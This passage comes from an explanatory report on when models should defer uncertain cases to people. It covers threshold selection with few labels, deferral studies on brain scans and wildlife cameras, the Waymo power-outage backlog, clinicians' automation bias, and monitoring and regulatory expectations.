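$$\phi(\tau)=\frac{|A_\tau|}{n},\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of wrong predictions in }A_\tau}{|A_\tau|}$$

Papers call $\phi$ the coverage, but it is unrelated to the coverage of conformal sets. The ten tiles that illustrated the ECE give three points on the curve:

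| Accept if confidence is at least | Share accepted | Accuracy of accepted tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 60% |

This curve is almost flat, so deferring half of the tiles would gain nothing. With a perfect ranking, the office could accept 60% of the tiles without error.

*Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, but the office will use only one point on it. On EuroSAT, the class Gaussians of Lin and colleagues allowed about 45% of tiles to be accepted at 77% accuracy, far better than with softmax confidence. Even so, each accepted tile would cost 4.6 on average at the office's prices, so reviewing all of them would be cheaper. Temperature scaling hardly changes the curve and only helps the office find the point where accuracy reaches 95%.

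Choosing the threshold directly from error rates on a labelled sample is risky. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested this with five generative VLMs on questions about medical images. For each model, they took the most permissive threshold with at most 20% errors on the labelled questions. On new questions, the error rate exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. Such a threshold leaves little or no margin below the error limit, and the search tends to select thresholds whose error rate in the sample was low by chance.

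The Learn-then-Test method avoids this. It computes an upper limit on the error rate for each of 100 candidate thresholds, set so that all the limits hold at once with 95% probability, and uses only thresholds whose limit is below the target. The error rate at these thresholds exceeded 20% in only 1 of 210 cases. But often no threshold qualified, and with a target of 5%, none did in any of 462 combinations.

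An error rate below 5% is hard to demonstrate with few labels. For a single threshold fixed in advance, doing so with 95% confidence takes 59 accepted tiles with no errors, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. With one error it takes 93 tiles, and with two it takes 124. If the office chooses among 100 thresholds using the same tiles, it needs 149 with no errors.

### Brain scans and a change of patients

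In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested deferral on brain scans. They asked eight generative VLMs whether a slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 1,206 slices from treated brain tumour patients, 70% were positive. Another 2,682 slices came from healthy volunteers.

On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold kept errors among any model's accepted answers to 5% or less, even though the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the outcomes. With 10% errors allowed, Gemma-4-12B's answers could be accepted on 24.4% of the slices, and every other model's on at most 2.5%. The last two columns of the table show the share of patients' slices on which answers could be accepted with at most 20% errors. One column uses a confidence threshold, and the other ignores confidence and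 accepts every "yes", every "no" or every answer, whichever works best.

| Model | Positive slices found (%) | Healthy slices cleared (%) | Accepted by confidence (%) | Accepted by answer alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 42.3 | 95.7 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 42.4 | 72.7 | 0 | 35.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 61.6 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 51.9 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 63.7 | 62.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69.0 | 69.0 | 57.8 | 0 |

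For two models, ignoring the confidence worked better than using it. Gemma's confidence mostly depended on which answer it gave. It averaged 97% for "yes" and about 90% for "no", whether the answer was right or wrong.

This has an odd consequence when the population changes. Let $q$ be the share of "yes" answers, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the mean confidence of "yes" and "no", and $a_1$ and $a_0$ the shares of each that are right. The covariance between confidence $c$ and correctness $z$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) is

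$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,z)=q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0)(a_1-a_0)+\text{the average covariance within each answer}$$

Among patients, 83% of Gemma's "yes" answers and 44% of its "no" answers were right, so the first term is positive. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so the first term is negative. For all eight models, the correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups. If only 10% of the patients' slices had been positive, 81% of Gemma's "yes" answers would have been wrong instead of 17%.

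Testing a deferral threshold on healthy people could badly mislead a hospital. InternVL2.5-8B would meet a 5% error limit on healthy people without deferring any cases, because it nearly always answers "no", but it misses more than half of the positive slices in patients.

The labels came from outlines that experts drew using several types of scan, so a marked area may be invisible on the one slice the model saw. Some of the counted errors may therefore be reasonable answers. But when Sabbaghziarani and colleagues kept only large lesions and clearly separate negatives, the four models they rechecked still had no usable threshold at 5%.

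### Wildlife cameras at new sites

Ecologists use motion-triggered cameras that produce far more pictures than people can sort. The models that could sort them are mostly conventional detectors and classifiers, but users set confidence thresholds for them in the same way as for vision-language models. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) warns that such models tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals, and that accuracy routinely drops at a new site.

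In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), researchers tuned thresholds on 4,626 validation images and applied them unchanged to pictures from the United Kingdom, which were outside the training distribution. Accuracy was 88.9%, against 88.8% with the default settings. The model mistook fewer empty pictures for animals, but the share of each class that it found, averaged across classes, fell from 86.6% to 81.3%. The remaining errors came from the model confusing one class with another, which no threshold could fix.

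Underconfidence can also be a problem. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a model for African tropical forests, had an ECE of 0.17 on videos from its intended use because it was right more often than its confidence implied. One planned use is filtering alarms about animals raiding crops. A 90% threshold would suppress many correct alarms, so the paper advises recalibrating the model before relying on one.

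### When every case needs help at once

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that lets robots defer too. A language model proposes next steps, and if the conformal set contains more than one, the robot asks a person for help. The guarantee does not cover perception errors, and it assumes that a person is available and helps faithfully.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a confirmation request. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog that added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service.

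Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes and more than 60 cars that people had to move by hand. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports a 53-minute wait.

Each deferral may be sensible on its own, but a distribution shift makes many cases doubtful at once. The formula for when to defer then fails because it treats the burden of a review as fixed, however many are waiting. If a surveyor can check 100 image tiles a day and 2,000 arrive, deferring 5% of them uses all of the surveyor's capacity. If a new sensor raises the deferral rate to 20%, the backlog grows by 300 tiles a day.

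Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during a regional power outage, so cars don't have to request confirmation at every traffic light that is out. This avoids a queue of requests, but it also removes the check on each car's decision, so it is safe only if the cars handle such junctions well.

### What people do with the confidence

Simulations of deferral usually assume that a person who receives a deferred case decides as if the AI didn't exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians and 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. The table covers the decisions for which the AI was likely to do harm, nearly always because its prediction was wrong.

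| | Treatment accuracy (%) | Needed treatments missed (%) | Unneeded treatments given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| AI's prediction shown | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| AI defers to the clinician | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Deferral prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed in advance that a deferral gave no information about the patient, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians new to such tools and by 2 points among the others, though that comparison was exploratory.

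Showing a wrong answer can do more damage than showing none. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

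Showing people a model's confidence only partly helps them decide when to rely on it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which displayed confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but didn't by itself improve joint decisions. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answer. However, Jabbour and colleagues cite *Learning to Trust* (2026), an online experiment with overconfident and even reversed confidence scores, as evidence that people can learn from experience how far to trust an AI.

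The office's safest option is to have the surveyor label deferred tiles without seeing the model's answers. It can also mix in some accepted tiles so that the surveyor can't tell which ones were deferred.

### Why few labels raise the stakes

The office has to adapt the model, calibrate it, choose a threshold and test the result, and it can't use a label for the test if it has already used it for one of the first three steps. This conflict is often hard to see in research on adaptation. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) points out that the standard protocol for adapting CLIP with a few labels per class implicitly assumes extra labelled data for tuning.

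Extra validation labels made a difference in *LAMP* (2026), a method that can add information from CLIP's inner layers to its predictions. On EuroSAT, with four training images and only one validation image per class, tuning left out the inner layers in 19 of 20 trials. With four validation images per class, using the inner layers raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 or 4.9 points, depending on the encoder.

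Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi compared using all the available labels to set the threshold for answering with using half of them to train a better confidence score. With 500 labelled questions, one VLM could answer 48.7% of new questions within a guaranteed 20% error limit when all the labels went into setting the threshold. Splitting the labels reduced this to 5.1%, because too few were left to prove that the threshold met the error limit. With 1,000 labels and a single threshold for all five models, splitting the labels raised the share of questions answered from 6.8% to 37.6%.

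Rare classes may go unmeasured. Even if 200 random tiles include two greenhouses and the model gets both right, its true error rate on greenhouses could be as high as 78%.

Making up the shortage with the model's own confident answers can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose the territory has 100 greenhouse tiles, and the model confidently labels 30 of them annual crop and 5 greenhouse. Retraining on those answers would give it six wrong labels for every right one. In the next round it will probably mislabel more greenhouses, with higher confidence, so more wrong labels will pass the threshold. If the office also tests on these labels, the model's accuracy will appear to rise. Correcting the errors requires labels from a person who hasn't seen the model's answers.

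### Dividing 200 labels

With 200 labels and ten classes, the office could divide them like this:

| Use | Labels | Which tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing versions of the model, fitting the temperature, choosing the threshold | 60 | Random, from the whole territory |
| Rare or costly classes | 40 | Searched for |
| Final test | 100 | 70 random tiles above the chosen threshold, 30 below it |

The surveyor should label the first 60 tiles before doing anything else. These labels are enough to reveal gross overconfidence and to decide whether to borrow a temperature or fit one. If accuracy is so poor that almost no tile can be trusted at 95%, the office should spend the other 140 labels on adapting the model or finding a better one.

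None of the 200 labels are used for adaptation at first, because there are too few to both train and test a model on ten classes well, and label-free methods leave them all available. The 40 searched tiles can be used to check whether the model recognises greenhouses at all, but they can't be included in any average.

Last, the office tests the model on 100 labeled tiles that it has not used to make any earlier choice. It takes 70 from above the threshold, where an error would reach the map, and 30 from below, to check whether it is deferring tiles that the model would have got right. To estimate accuracy for the whole territory, it weights the two groups by their actual shares of the territory's tiles.

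If predictions on acceptable tiles were right only 75% of the time, the 70 tiles would contain about 17 errors, which would be easy to notice. Showing that the error rate is below 5% is harder, because all 70 predictions would have to be right. A model with a true error rate of 2% would get all 70 right only about a quarter of the time.

Whether the office needs this proof depends on what it has promised. Average cost depends on the expected error rate, not on the worst plausible one. With two errors in 70 and a uniform prior on the error rate, the expected rate is about 4%, so acting costs roughly 0.8 per tile, slightly less than review. An office that has guaranteed its users at most 5% errors can't accept the same result.

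### Safeguards, in order

Before running the model, the office should screen tiles for cloud, blur, missing data and unusual brightness, and send those that fail to the surveyor without a model label. A generative model's own confidence can't replace this screening, because such models have stayed confident in near darkness. A check for unfamiliar images should compare each tile with those in the labelled sample, and tiles from a new sensor or season should count as unfamiliar until someone has tested the model on that sensor or season.

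After the model runs, the office applies the threshold and tracks the share of tiles deferred. Tracking this share requires no labels, and a sudden rise is an early warning of both a shift and a backlog. The office should decide in advance what to do when the surveyor can't keep up, and leaving tiles blank is better than quietly lowering the threshold.

Results by class and by site come next, each with the number of labels it is based on, because a good average can hide a class that the model nearly always misses. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) likewise calls for tests at unseen camera sites, rather than on random pictures from familiar ones, before anyone deploys a wildlife model.

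Every month, the surveyor should relabel a random sample of accepted tiles without seeing the model's answers. With a sample of 50 tiles, the office could suspend automatic labelling if it finds five or more errors. If the true error rate is 3%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in fewer than 2% of months. If the rate has risen to 15%, there is an 89% chance of a suspension in the first month. Smaller increases take longer to detect, so the office should also add up the errors over several months.

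Before automatic labelling starts, the office should write down the conditions for withdrawing it. Besides the five errors, these might include a doubling of the deferred share, a change of model version or label list, or a single class whose errors cost more than the model saves. After a withdrawal, the surveyor labels a new random sample before automatic labelling resumes.

### What regulators ask for

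Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A diagnostic product is likely to count as high-risk, but an ordinary land-cover map probably isn't.

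*OmniMed-Jev* (2026) says that regulators and professional bodies expect developers to describe calibrated uncertainty and deferral for each case. But Article 15 sets no numerical level and doesn't mention calibrated confidence, so a provider could declare a good average accuracy and leave the confidence scores untested.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices with non-binding recommendations and an appendix on validating performance. A summary by the law firm Fenwick, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, lists sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and predictive values among the draft's metrics. It also mentions results for patient subgroups, and repeatability studies to help quantify the uncertainty of a device's output. Repeatability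 doesn't establish calibration, because a device can give the same wrong answer every time.

In October 2026 the guidance was still a draft, which the FDA planned to finalise within 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For generative models, the FDA has so far issued only a discussion paper, in August 2026. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper sets no current expectations but raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own product.
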